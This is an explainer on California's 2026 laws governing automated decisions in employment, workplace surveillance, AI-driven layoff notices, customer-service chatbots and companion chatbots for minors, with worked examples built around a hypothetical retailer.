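A vendor that performs a traditional employer function, such as screening applicants, becomes the employer's agent and so an "employer" under the Act, whether or not it uses an ADS. Orrick's *California’s New AI Employment Rules* (2025) traces this definition to *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, and concludes that the definition probably doesn't extend the Act much. A firm that screens applicants for a client is plainly at risk of liability. It is less clear whether a developer that only licenses software is liable, because the council left that question to the legislature.

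### Which tools fall under which rules

| | ADMT rules | ADS rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses under the CCPA | Employers under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, and their agents |
| Decisions covered | Finance, housing, education, employment and health care | Employment only |
| Role of the tool | Replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Makes a decision or helps a person make one |
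| Effect of genuine human review | Takes the tool outside the rules | None |
| Main duties | Notice, opt-out or an exception, explanation and risk assessment | No discrimination; four years of records |

If the Ohio retailer from the earlier example screens job applications in California with software that rejects some applicants automatically, both sets of rules apply. The retailer needs a risk assessment, and from January 1, 2027 it must give applicants notice and explain decisions on request. It can refuse opt-outs if the software only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A sound bias test would help show that this exception applies, and would also be evidence in the retailer's favor if a rejected applicant sued.

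If a qualified recruiter reviews every application and can overrule the software, only the ADS rules apply to the screening. The same is true of a system that chooses who sees a job advertisement. Advertising is not a significant decision under the ADMT rules, but the Civil Rights Council warns about systems that steer ads for cashier jobs to women.

If a for-profit vocational school meets a CCPA threshold and its plagiarism software suspends students without human involvement, the ADMT rules apply but the ADS rules don't, because the decision doesn't concern employment. The admission exception doesn't cover suspensions, so the school must let students either opt out or appeal to a person who can reverse the decision.

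## Using AI to discipline, dismiss, monitor or lay off staff

Four of the laws Newsom signed on September 30 concern how employers use technology on their staff. SB 947 regulates automated discipline and dismissal, AB 1883 bans AI tools that read employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, AB 1331 restricts surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and SB 951 adds information about AI to layoff notices. SB 947 becomes operative on July 1, 2027. The other three set no date, so they take effect on January 1, 2027. AB 1883 and AB 1331 set no minimum number of employees.

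The legislature narrowed all four bills before passing them, and some published descriptions are outdated. GovBuddy posts the enacted texts, but the summaries at the top of those pages describe earlier drafts. WilmerHale says SB 947 also restricts "behavioral analyses", a term that does not appear in the enacted law.

### What SB 947 counts as an automated decision system

Under SB 947, an automated decision system (ADS) is a computational process that meets all of these conditions:

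- It derives from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI.
- It issues simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation.
- Its output assists or replaces a person's discretionary decision.
- It materially affects people.

The definition of an ADS excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity and access management tools, calculators, databases and datasets. It does not mention spreadsheets. A spreadsheet that lists each worker's hours is only a compilation of data, but one with a formula that ranks workers may be data analytics that issues a score. An employer that uses the ranking to dismiss the bottom five should treat the spreadsheet as an ADS.

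A tool counts as an ADS even if it only assists a manager, so the definition covers far more software than CalPrivacy's definition of ADMT. Most of the employer's duties, however, arise only when it relies on the system, solely or primarily, for a "disciplinary or termination decision". Those duties do not cover hiring, promotion or pay decisions. SB 947 does not define "disciplinary". A written warning or an unpaid suspension plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether cutting a low-scoring worker's shifts does. An employer that cuts shifts as a punishment should assume that the cut qualifies.

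The law protects employees, and the legislature removed independent contractors from it. But a company "employs" anyone it engages, suffers or permits to work, so calling someone a contractor does not by itself determine whether the law protects them.

SB 947 has two exemptions. A union contract can waive the law if the waiver is explicit, the contract sets pay and working conditions, and it "provides protection from algorithmic management". The law does not define that phrase either. The law also does not apply where a federal statute, regulation or binding contract on aircraft development, defense, space or national security makes the system reasonably necessary.

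### Uses that SB 947 bans outright

An employer may not use an ADS to do any of the following, even if it is not disciplining anyone:

- violate labor, workplace safety, employment or civil rights law, or prevent compliance with it
- infer an employee's protected status, such as race, religion or disability
- predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising legal rights

Tobey and colleagues call the ban on predicting which employees will exercise their rights and punishing them for it unique and broadly worded. The ban would cover an employer that buys software to estimate which employees will join a union or file an injury claim, and then cuts those employees' hours. Because the text joins "predict" and "take adverse action" with "and", a prediction alone does not seem to breach it. But an employer would have trouble explaining why it wanted a list of likely union members,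 and later dismissing someone on the list would look like retaliation.

SB 947's ban on inferring protected status could apply to companies that test their software for racial bias. These companies often don't know their employees' race, so they estimate it from names and addresses, and SB 947 has no exception for bias testing. A company could argue that its testing software isn't an ADS, because nobody uses the estimates to make decisions about individual people. Testing with information that employees have volunteered is safer.

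A separate clause bans retaliation, whether or not the employer uses software to carry it out. An employer may not dismiss, threaten to dismiss, demote, suspend or otherwise discriminate against employees for using their rights under SB 947. The clause also protects employees who cooperate in an investigation or complain to the Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labor-law enforcement division.

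### Relying on an ADS to discipline or dismiss someone

An employer may not rely *solely* on an ADS to make a disciplinary or termination decision. An employer that relies *primarily* on the output must take these steps:

1. Direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews or witness interviews.
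2. Set the output aside if the employer can't corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
3. Give the employee a written notice at the same time as the decision.
4. If the employee asks, provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used. The employer must anonymize any information about other people.

The notice must be a separate document, written plainly in the language the employer routinely uses with its staff. The employer may send it by email or provide a link to it. It must state that the employer relied primarily on an ADS, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that the employer may not retaliate. It must also name a person who can explain the decision, and state the worker's right to a description of the data.

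SB 947 sets no qualifications for the reviewer and no deadline for describing the data, and it gives the employee no right of appeal. The reviewer may work entirely from the data that produced the score. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, objects that this amounts to checking "a machine's homework using the machine's own numbers". That criticism is fair for some errors. A reviewer who rereads the scanning records could catch a miscalculated rate, but might never learn that a worker's equipment was broken.

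SB 947 also shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an enforcement agency has shown that the employer used an ADS to make a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer with no record of its reasons could therefore lose even if its manager behaved properly. The clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", wording left over from a draft that covered gig workers locked out of an app. The same sentence also mentions termination decisions, which weakens any argument that the burden does not shift when an employer dismisses someone.

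### A warehouse worker with a low productivity score

Suppose the Ohio retailer from the earlier examples also runs a warehouse in California. Its software calculates how many items each worker picks per hour and how long each goes without scanning anything. In August 2027, after three weeks of low scores, the software flags a worker for dismissal. No union contract waives SB 947.

In a 2018 letter to the National Labor Relations Board about a dismissed worker in Baltimore, a lawyer for Amazon described a similar system that "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity without input from supervisors, SmarterArticles recounts. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. SmarterArticles argues that California has now written this override into law, but SB 947 also requires the employer to direct someone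 to corroborate the decision. It is not enough for supervisors to have a power to override that they never use.

If the retailer's manager merely opens a list of flagged workers and clicks "approve", the retailer has in substance relied solely on the software. Even if the click made its reliance only primary, the retailer would still lack human corroboration of the output. Sending the notice would not fix this, because the notice would have to state falsely that a person had corroborated the output. The software would also be ADMT, because the manager's approval fails CalPrivacy's test of human involvement. The retailer would therefore owe the worker a pre-use notice, an opt-out or an appeal, and an explanation on request.

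Now suppose the manager investigates by checking the scanning records, reading the worker's file and talking to the worker and the shift supervisor. If the manager finds that a conveyor broke down on six of the days in question, the score is misleading and the retailer can't use it to dismiss the worker. The retailer could still discipline the worker on separate evidence, such as unexplained absences.

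If the investigation supports the score, the retailer can go ahead. Sending the notice takes little effort and is much safer than claiming that none is owed because the retailer relied on the investigation rather than the software. The flag started the process, and the complaint is still about productivity as the software measured it.

An investigation like this one should also pass CalPrivacy's human involvement test, so the ADMT rules would not apply to the decision. Rechecking only the scanning records may satisfy SB 947, but it would probably fail CalPrivacy's test, which requires the reviewer to also analyze other relevant information. A company that wants one review procedure for both sets of rules should follow CalPrivacy's test and add the notice SB 947 requires.

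Suppose instead that the worker has two written warnings for driving a forklift dangerously and has missed four shifts, and the manager gives the low score little weight. The retailer has then not relied primarily on the software, so it doesn't have to corroborate the score, send the notice or describe the data. SB 947 doesn't define how much weight makes reliance "primary". A sensible test is whether the retailer would have dismissed the worker without the score.

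The other factors also need to be independent of the software. If the same system recorded the missed shifts, or if the supervisor wrote a poor evaluation after seeing the score, the retailer may be counting the software's output more than once.

| What the manager does | SB 947 | ADMT rules |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the flag without checking it | Violation | Pre-use notice, opt-out or appeal, explanation and risk assessment |
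| Investigates and finds that the evidence supports the score | Notice, and a description of the data on request | No notice or opt-out if the review meets the human-involvement test; tracking may still need a risk assessment |
| Investigates and finds the score misleading | Retailer may not use the score | Same as above |
| Treats the score as a minor factor | No notice or corroboration, but the retailer may have to prove how little it relied on the score | Same as above |

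The Civil Rights Council's rules apply to every row of the table. If the worker slowed down because of a disability or a pregnancy, a careful investigation does not excuse the employer for using a discriminatory standard.

Large warehouses must also follow California's older law on work quotas. Labor Code section 2101 bars an employer from punishing a worker for missing a quota that left no time to use the bathroom, according to a California Legislature analysis. An employee who suspects that a quota broke this law can request the last 90 days of their own work-speed data. A warehouse worker may learn more from this data than from the description SB 947 provides. An employer that gives SB 947's notice must still give any notice the quota law requires.

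### Records that serve all three sets of rules

One file for each decision can provide most of the evidence that an employer would need under SB 947, the ADMT rules and the Civil Rights Council's rules. It should contain:

- the score or flag, its date, the software version and the underlying data
- the reviewer's name, training and authority to reject the flag
- what the reviewer examined, what the employee said and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed
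- the weight that the reviewer gave to each reason for the decision
- copies of the notices and of any description of the data

The employer should also keep its latest bias test and a note of what it changed as a result. SB 947 sets no retention period, but the Civil Rights Council requires employers to keep ADS data for four years, so four years is a sensible minimum for the whole file. The file should also include flags that reviewers rejected, because they are good evidence that reviewers don't just approve whatever the software recommends.

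The notices are harder to combine, because an ADMT notice comes before the employer uses the tool and the SB 947 notice comes with the decision.

### How SB 947 differs from the bill that Newsom vetoed

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 passed both houses in September 2025, but Newsom vetoed it. McNerney introduced SB 947 in response on February 2, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). LegiScan's *SB 7* (2025) records that the veto still stood in March 2026.

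SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers about an ADS at least 30 days before first using it for employment decisions, to keep a list of every such system and to tell job applicants if they used one in hiring. It also covered independent contractors. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the notice requirements would apply even to businesses using harmless tools, and he cited the rules CalPrivacy was then completing.

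SB 947 does not require those advance notices. An employer that uses an ADS only to plan shifts or rank applicants does not have to notify anyone under SB 947. The change matters less for businesses covered by the CCPA, because the ADMT rules still require a pre-use notice for many decisions.

SB 947 also requires weaker human review than SB 7. Under SB 7, a reviewer had to look at the system's output and gather any other relevant information, whereas SB 947 lets the reviewer choose between the system's own data and other information.

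The 2026 bill lost more provisions in the legislature. According to the bill history on CalMatters, earlier versions required the notice even when an ADS only assisted a disciplinary decision. They also entitled workers to a copy of 12 months of their data, rather than a description, and let them sue for damages.

### Whether the objections fit the text

The California Chamber of Commerce complained of broad definitions and undefined standards. It also cited compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Its complaint about definitions is only partly convincing. "Data analytics" could describe much ordinary office software, but if the software only informs a manager's judgment, SB 947 requires little of the employer beyond obeying the outright bans.

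The Chamber's objection to undefined standards is stronger. Nearly everything in the law depends on whether an employer relied "primarily" on a system, but the text provides no test for that. The uncertainty is harder on employers because they bear the burden of proving that they stayed within this undefined limit. Cautious employers will probably send the notice whenever a score played a noticeable part in a decision.

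The unions argued that workers need a person to check the software. McNerney made a similar case after the 2025 veto, saying that hundreds of "bossware" products were on sale and that some had caused accidental terminations, according to HR Dive. SB 947 should catch the crudest errors, such as a system that dismisses someone because it merged two workers' records. It offers less protection against a bad standard that the software applies accurately. A reviewer who confirms that a worker picked 80 items an hour has corroborated the output, even if that pace was reasonable.

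Lorena Gonzalez of the state labor federation, quoted by the Governor of California, said the four workplace bills would "ensure human oversight over this technology". SB 947 ensures human oversight of discipline and dismissal, but not of scheduling, pay or monitoring.

### AB 1883: reading emotions and collecting neural data

AB 1883 bans employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognize, infer or predict a person's emotional state or to collect neural data. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) defines neural data as information from measuring an employee's central or peripheral nervous system. A headband that measures brain activity collects neural data, but a camera that estimates concentration from someone's face does not, because the definition excludes anything inferred from nonneural information. The ban on emotion recognition may still cover the camera.

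The term "workplace surveillance tool" is broad and includes cameras, microphones, time trackers and location trackers, but the ban is narrow. After the legislature passed the bill, the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) described it as "severely restraining" productivity monitoring and site-access monitoring. The enacted text does not severely restrain either one unless the tool also uses AI to read emotions or collect neural data. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* correctly notes that the bill leaves most workplace surveillance legal.

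The Farm Bureau may have been describing an earlier version of the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the April 2026 version would also have banned inferences from a person's gait and allowed facial recognition only for unlocking devices and secure areas. The Farm Bureau also reported that employees could sue under the bill. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, amendments removed the private right of action, although one clause of the final text still lists an employee among those who may recover a penalty.

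The safety exception is ambiguous. Under it, the section does not prohibit a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that an employer may use emotion recognition or neural data if the purpose is safety, or only that employers may keep using tools that use neither. The wording slightly favors the first reading, since a safety exception that covered only tools already outside the ban would have no effect. HR Dive also reported that the bill would permit surveillance tools for ensuring safety. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act bans AI that infers emotions at work but expressly excepts medical and safety uses.

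A trucking company's dashboard camera that detects closing eyelids is probably lawful on either reading of the exception, because drowsiness is not obviously an emotion. A headset that uses AI to measure a driver's brain activity for signs of fatigue collects neural data, so it is lawful only on the permissive reading. The company would be wise to use the headset data only for safety, because it could hardly claim the exception if it also used the data to rate drivers.

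A strict reading of the ban could also cover call-center software that scores a customer's mood from a recorded call. The ban refers to "an individual's" emotional state rather than an employee's, and the software records the employee as well. The Ohio retailer could reduce this risk by having the software analyze only the customer's side of the call and by keeping mood scores out of its staff ratings.

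Job applicants are not employees, so AB 1883 doesn't cover a video-interview tool that assesses a candidate's enthusiasm. The Civil Rights Council's rules do cover it.

### AB 1331: surveillance in bathrooms

Under AB 1331, an employer may not use any surveillance tool, with or without AI, to monitor employees in a workplace bathroom unless a court orders it. GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) shows that the enacted law applies to no other rooms. A 2025 version would have covered off-duty areas designated by the employer, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *AB 1331* (2025). An older law, Labor Code section 435, still bans audio and video recording in locker rooms and changing rooms.

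Employees may also leave surveillance tools outside when they go into a bathroom, unless another law requires them to remain available during meal or rest periods. An employer can still require staff to carry a badge or personal alarm for identification, for safety or for opening a locked bathroom, as long as the device does not detect or record sound or video and has no AI embedded in or attached to it.

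If the retailer's handheld warehouse scanners contain a camera or a microphone, it can't require workers to take them into the bathroom. It should tell workers that they may leave the scanners outside and provide a safe place to put them. The retailer is not in breach if a worker voluntarily carries one in, but it still may not use the scanner to monitor anyone there.

The law allows an employer to check a tool for the "one-time entry and exit" of a bathroom. The retailer could therefore record when a worker went in and came out, but the phrase gives little support for keeping a running total of bathroom time. If the productivity software counts that time as idle and the retailer then disciplines the worker, SB 947 and the quota law may apply.

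Smoke detectors, carbon monoxide detectors and automatic weapon scanners are not surveillance tools under AB 1331. Like AB 1883 and SB 947, the law also exempts certain federal aviation, space and defense work.

Newsom issued separate signing messages for AB 1331 and AB 1883, and his office's announcement links to both. The messages give his views on the bills but do not change any duty in them. Both laws add a "Part 5.8" to the same division of the Labor Code, so a company's policy should cite them by section number rather than by part. AB 1331 adds sections 1560 to 1565, and AB 1883 adds sections 1580 to 1583.

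### SB 951: layoffs that AI causes

SB 951 amends Cal/WARN, which already requires 60 days' notice before an employer does any of the following at a covered establishment:

- lays off 50 or more employees within 30 days
- moves all or most of its operations at least 100 miles away
- ends all or most of its operations there

SB 951 does not change the notice period or these thresholds. A company that replaces 45 support agents with a chatbot and lays off no one else does not have to give notice under Cal/WARN, so SB 951 does not apply.

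The new duty arises when AI or other automated technology causes the layoffs, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. Warehouse robots count as well as chatbots. According to the chaptered text on GovBuddy, the notice must then include:

- the statement "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top
- the number of layoffs substantially due to automation, with their occupations and work locations
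- the functions of those workers that the technology will automate
- the specific category or type of AI system or other technology

The law doesn't require a company to name the product. "A generative AI chatbot for customer support" would probably be specific enough, but "artificial intelligence" would not. The notice goes to the affected employees, the state Employment Development Department, the local workforce board and the chief elected officials of the city and county. The department must publish a summary of these notices online and post statewide totals every quarter, so reporters and investors will probably learn what a company disclosed.

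The bill was largely meant to make this information public. According to a July 2026 California Legislature analysis, policymakers lacked reliable data on when and where AI was contributing to layoffs and hiring freezes. The April version of the bill went much further. According to an earlier California Legislature analysis, it would have required 90 days' notice, barred employers from discharging affected workers during that period, and required notice when AI led a company to stop hiring for a job. The enacted law does not require notice when hiring stops. The Employment Development Department must report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028, and may recommend such a requirement in that report.

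A later draft covered only job losses caused "in whole" by automation, according to another California Legislature analysis. Almost any company could have avoided that duty by citing a second reason for its cuts. The law was then widened by adding the words "or in substantial part", which make the duty much harder to avoid.

#### Establishing the cause

SB 951 has no test for what is "substantial", and nobody outside the company certifies the cause before the notice goes out, so the employer must judge for itself. It can reasonably ask, for each group of jobs, whether it would be cutting those jobs now if it had not adopted the technology.

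Suppose the Ohio retailer closes a California call center with 120 employees. The chatbot has taken over the work of 80 of them, and the other 40 handled telephone orders, which have been falling for years. The retailer should report 80 layoffs as substantially due to automation. Its best evidence would be documents from before the decision, such as the business case for the chatbot, forecasts of call volume, and staffing plans with and without the chatbot. An explanation that managers write after the layoffs would be much less convincing.

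Some cases are harder:

- A company cuts staff to pay for its investment in AI. The technology has not replaced those workers, so the new items probably don't apply.
- AI tools let five employees do the work of eight, and the company lays off the other three. No system performs a whole job, but the technology has still automated part of the work. If cuts like these add up to a mass layoff, the company should include the new items.
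- A company lays people off because it expects AI to do their work later. The notice must describe functions that the technology "will" automate, so planned automation appears to count.

In Cal/WARN, "termination" means closing operations at a site, while in SB 947 it most naturally means dismissing an employee. SB 947 has no exception for layoffs, so an employer that uses productivity scores to choose whom to lay off should assume that both laws apply. It would then owe each affected employee 60 days' notice under Cal/WARN and, if it relied primarily on the scores, the SB 947 notice as well.

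The notice should also match what the company says elsewhere. If its chief executive tells investors that AI allowed it to close a call center, but the layoff notice does not mention AI, the executive's statement can be used as evidence against the company.

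## Running a chatbot for customers or companionship

AB 1609 covers customer-service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companion chatbots at businesses of any size fall under SB 243, a 2025 law, and SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. One chatbot can fall under all three laws, because whether AB 1609 applies depends on what a company uses the chatbot for, while whether the other two apply depends mainly on what it can do.

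### Telling the two kinds apart

Both kinds of chatbot answer people in adaptive, human-like language. A company uses a customer-service chatbot to help people buy, receive or get support for its goods or services. A companion chatbot can meet a user's social needs, for example by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A chatbot can fit this definition even if the company doesn't market it as a companion. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that the definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, if they can recall past conversations and meet social needs when a user prompts them to.

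SB 243 excludes three kinds of product from the definition, and SB 1119 adopts the same exclusions:

- a bot whose only use is customer service, technical assistance, internal research or a similar business purpose
- a video-game feature that can discuss only the game
- a stand-alone voice assistant that neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke an emotional response

Whether a mixed-use chatbot counts as a companion chatbot depends on the word "only". Suppose the Ohio retailer's support chatbot handles returns and delivery questions. If a customer mentions a bad week and the chatbot offers a sympathetic sentence before going back to the order, its use is still customer service. If the retailer adds a "style friend" that remembers each customer, asks about their weekend and will chat about anything, the chatbot is also a companion chatbot, and the retailer has duties under all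 three laws.

A support bot is harder to classify if it runs on a general model and will talk about anything when the customer insists. The exclusion refers to how the bot "is used" but doesn't specify whose use counts, so the customer's might count as well as the company's. The retailer can avoid the argument by limiting the bot to store business and not letting it remember personal conversations between visits. It should also test whether a persistent user can get the bot to act as a friend.

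AB 1609 could also cover a companion app that answers billing questions, but the law has an exception that may help such an app. Its definition of services leaves out "services or parts of services" that offer a free option with a chance to pay later. A large company whose only product is a free app with paid upgrades may therefore fall outside AB 1609, though the wording leaves some doubt about its paying subscribers.

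### What AB 1609 requires

The chaptered text on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site sets out these duties, which start on January 1, 2027:

1. **Disclose the chatbot.** The business may never represent it as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the business must disclose clearly that the chatbot is artificial, in the medium the customer is using. A notice on a website is no use to someone talking to a voice bot by phone.
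2. **Post the service number.** A business that serves Californians online and also has telephone support must display the number clearly on its website.
3. **Offer a human.** During regular business hours, customers must be able to ask for a person on every platform where the business provides customer service. A menu option is enough, as is a bot that understands ordinary requests such as "agent".
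4. **Connect the customer or book an appointment.** The business must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to give a specific appointment within one business day.
5. **Limit later waits.** Once a person has answered, the business must try in good faith to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and all waits under an hour in total.

A business without telephone support on January 1, 2027 doesn't have to add it if customers can promptly reach a person some other way. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Phone companies and water utilities are exempt for services that comply with the state utility regulator's service rules. Consumer reporting agencies are also exempt.

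A business meets the "good faith" standard if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable methods designed to achieve compliance. A retailer that staffs its desk sensibly has probably complied even if a product recall causes a 25-minute queue, but one that routinely schedules two agents for work that needs ten probably hasn't. Unforeseen circumstances and technical outages are also a defense. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. Customers can't sue under AB 1609.

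The definition of regular business hours covers the hours when the business customarily provides customer service, except holidays and days when it is ordinarily closed. It adds that these hours include "a 10-hour period per day over a five-day week" or eight hours a day for seven days. These could be minimums or just examples of normal schedules. An earlier draft plainly required at least 10 hours a day, and the legislature later moved the 10-hour figure from that clause into the definition. A company whose support desk is open only 40 hours a week would therefore be taking a risk.

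### A request ten minutes before closing

Suppose the Ohio retailer's support desk is open from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Ohio time, Monday to Friday. At 5:50 p.m. on a Friday, a customer in Fresno, where it is 2:50, types "let me talk to a person". AB 1609 has no clause on time zones, so the retailer's own hours presumably count, and the request falls within them.

The retailer has until 6:05 to connect the customer. The law doesn't cancel the request or shorten the 15 minutes when the desk closes, so an agent may have to stay late.

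Or it can book an appointment, which has to be at a specific time. "Monday at 10 a.m." works, but "someone will call you on Monday" doesn't. AB 1609 doesn't define a business day, but an appointment by 5:50 p.m. on Monday satisfies even the strictest reading. If Monday is a holiday, the deadline moves to Tuesday. The simplest solution is to program the chatbot to offer appointments automatically near closing time.

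If the chatbot tells the customer to try again on Monday, the retailer has done neither. Sending the customer to a contact form is also risky. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests that arrive by form, but this customer asked in the chat, so the limit may still apply.

If an agent picks up at 6:04 and needs a supervisor who has gone home, the agent should book a second call rather than leave the customer on hold. If the customer had first asked at 6:01, the retailer would not have had to connect them or book an appointment, since the duty to take such requests applies only during business hours.

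### What SB 243 already requires of companion chatbots

SB 243 has applied since January 1, 2026. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, gave its effective date as July 1, 2027, but Mayer Brown ties that date only to the annual reports that operators must send to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Operators already have these duties toward users of every age:

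- tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would think it was human
- maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol
- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, a duty that O'Melveny locates in a separate section of the law

When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. SB 1119 repeals those three duties on January 1, 2027, but keeps the duties toward all users.

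### How SB 1119 makes operators determine age

SB 1119 is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Raine had received tips from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

SB 243's protections for minors applied only when an operator knew a user's age, which gave operators little reason to find out. From January 1, 2027, an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, defined as anyone under 18.

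The method depends on how people reach the chatbot. In an app, the operator relies on the Digital Age Assurance Act, a 2025 law that also takes effect on January 1, 2027. The phone or computer prompts for an age when someone sets up an account, then sends apps one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The app's developer must request this signal when a user downloads and launches the app. Eichen and Leong explain that the law treats a developer who receives the signal as knowing the user's age range.

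A chatbot that people open in a web browser usually gets no such signal. The operator must then have reasonably determined that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The Attorney General proposed detailed rules in May 2026 and is due to finish them by the end of the year. Under the proposal, companies could use facial age estimation, government identification or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, but not a box that users tick to declare their age. An operator with both an app and a website can run fewer web checks by attaching the app's signal to the user's account.

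Protecting everyone instead avoids all this, but adults would be reluctant to accept it. The default limits would apply to them too, including two hours of chat a day, and the operator could lift those limits only if it actually knew that the user was not a child. The law also has a drafting flaw. The duties to assess risks and arrange audits apply to operators that allow children "once age has been determined", according to the chaptered text on CalMatters (2026), so an operator that never determines anyone's age could argue that it is exempt from both. A court might well reject that argument, so the operator should do the assessments and audits anyway.

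Starting on July 1, 2027, an operator that determines users' ages and excludes minors must publish a general description of its age checks. The rest of SB 1119's protections don't apply to it.

### Protections for child users

From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits children must set these defaults:

- no memory of past conversations
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single continuous session
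- at most two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots

Only a parent can change the defaults, which includes raising the time limits. If no parent's account is linked to the child's, the defaults stay on. The operator must also let parents block access completely for a child under 16, and it must actively promote these controls.

The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. They may return to saved conversations if the operator doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The operator may turn on memory for them by default if it has effective controls, such as preventing the chatbot from bringing up past conversations about subjects identified as risky.

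#### Crisis procedures

The operator needs a documented protocol that refers children to a crisis service. If the operator determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must alert the parent whose account is linked to the child's, offer the child a quick way to reach 988, the national crisis line, or a similar service, or do both. It may not alert the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. The enacted text gives operators this choice, although Lecher reported that they must alert parents whenever a chatbot detects such a threat.

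If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it no longer has a choice and must notify a parent if practicable. It must also preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years, both in that case and after it has acted on an imminent threat. A company that automatically deletes chats after 30 days will need an exception for these conversations.

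#### What the chatbot may not do

An operator must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing any of 14 things with a child. Some are obvious, such as encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating. Others concern the way that companion products keep people coming back:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
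- discouraging breaks, or using excessive flattery
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- trying to diagnose or treat the child's health, which would rule out a therapy chatbot for children unless it is a federally regulated medical device

A single bad reply isn't automatically a violation, because the duty is to take reasonable measures. SB 300, another 2026 bill, would have removed "reasonable measures" from SB 243's rule on sexual content and required operators to "prevent" it. Trade groups quoted in CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) objected that this would create something close to strict liability for software whose output is unpredictable. The bill stalled in the Assembly on August 30. Under SB 1119's wording, an operator can argue that it tested the chatbot and fixed the problems it found. It may well need to, because a harmed child or a parent can sue over these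 protections.

The ban on encouraging emotional reliance will probably be the hardest requirement to implement, because the chatbot has to support a distressed child well enough to refer them to help without presenting itself as a substitute for that help.

#### Advertising and data

An operator may not sell a child's personal information from the chatbot, show a child ads based on activity across other companies' services, or use personal information from the chat to target ads. It may show a clearly labelled ad based on the child's age, device, general location or interest in a product during that session. For example, it may show an ad for running shoes to a 15-year-old who asks about them, but it may not show that child an ad for diet pills in response to a comment about hating their body.

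### Risk assessments and audits

Tobey and colleagues describe SB 1119 as the only US law that requires companion-chatbot operators to both document a comprehensive risk assessment for children and undergo independent child-safety audits.

The operator must complete the assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must cover physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe how it tested for each harm and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running its own tests. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found and publish a child-safety policy describing its protections.

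A modification is substantial if it materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. Replacing the underlying model would usually qualify. An earlier draft required an assessment of every chatbot by July 1, 2027, but the enacted law doesn't. An operator that leaves an existing chatbot unchanged can delay the assessment until its next substantial modification, though the other protections still apply from July.

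An existing chatbot needs its first audit by January 1, 2029, and one that launches after that date needs an audit before release. Both then need an audit every two years. An update also needs an audit before release if its risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. Comparable chatbots can share an audit or assessment.

SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section, and only one can take effect. Which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, which creates the state's registry of AI auditors, became law. WilmerHale lists it among the bills that did, so companies should follow the second version, which omits the first version's detailed rules on auditor independence. Under either version, the operator must send the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days of receiving the audit and post a general summary online within 90 days.

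By January 1, 2028, and every two years after that, the operator must test whether representative children and parents can find and use its safety controls. It must also give outsiders a way to report child-safety incidents directly to the company.

### The ban on toys with companion chatbots

SB 867, the toy bill, is the second law from September 10 that amends SB 243. Its outcome was unclear from law-firm lists, but CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows that it became Chapter 189 on September 10, which matches Tobey and colleagues' report that Newsom signed two chatbot bills that day.

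SB 867 bans making or selling any toy that includes a companion chatbot, offering such a toy to a retailer, or holding it with intent to sell. The ban starts on January 1, 2027, under the general rule for new laws, and expires on January 1, 2031. SB 867 doesn't change SB 243's rules on minors, so it doesn't close the six-month gap that SB 1119 leaves between the old protections and the new ones.

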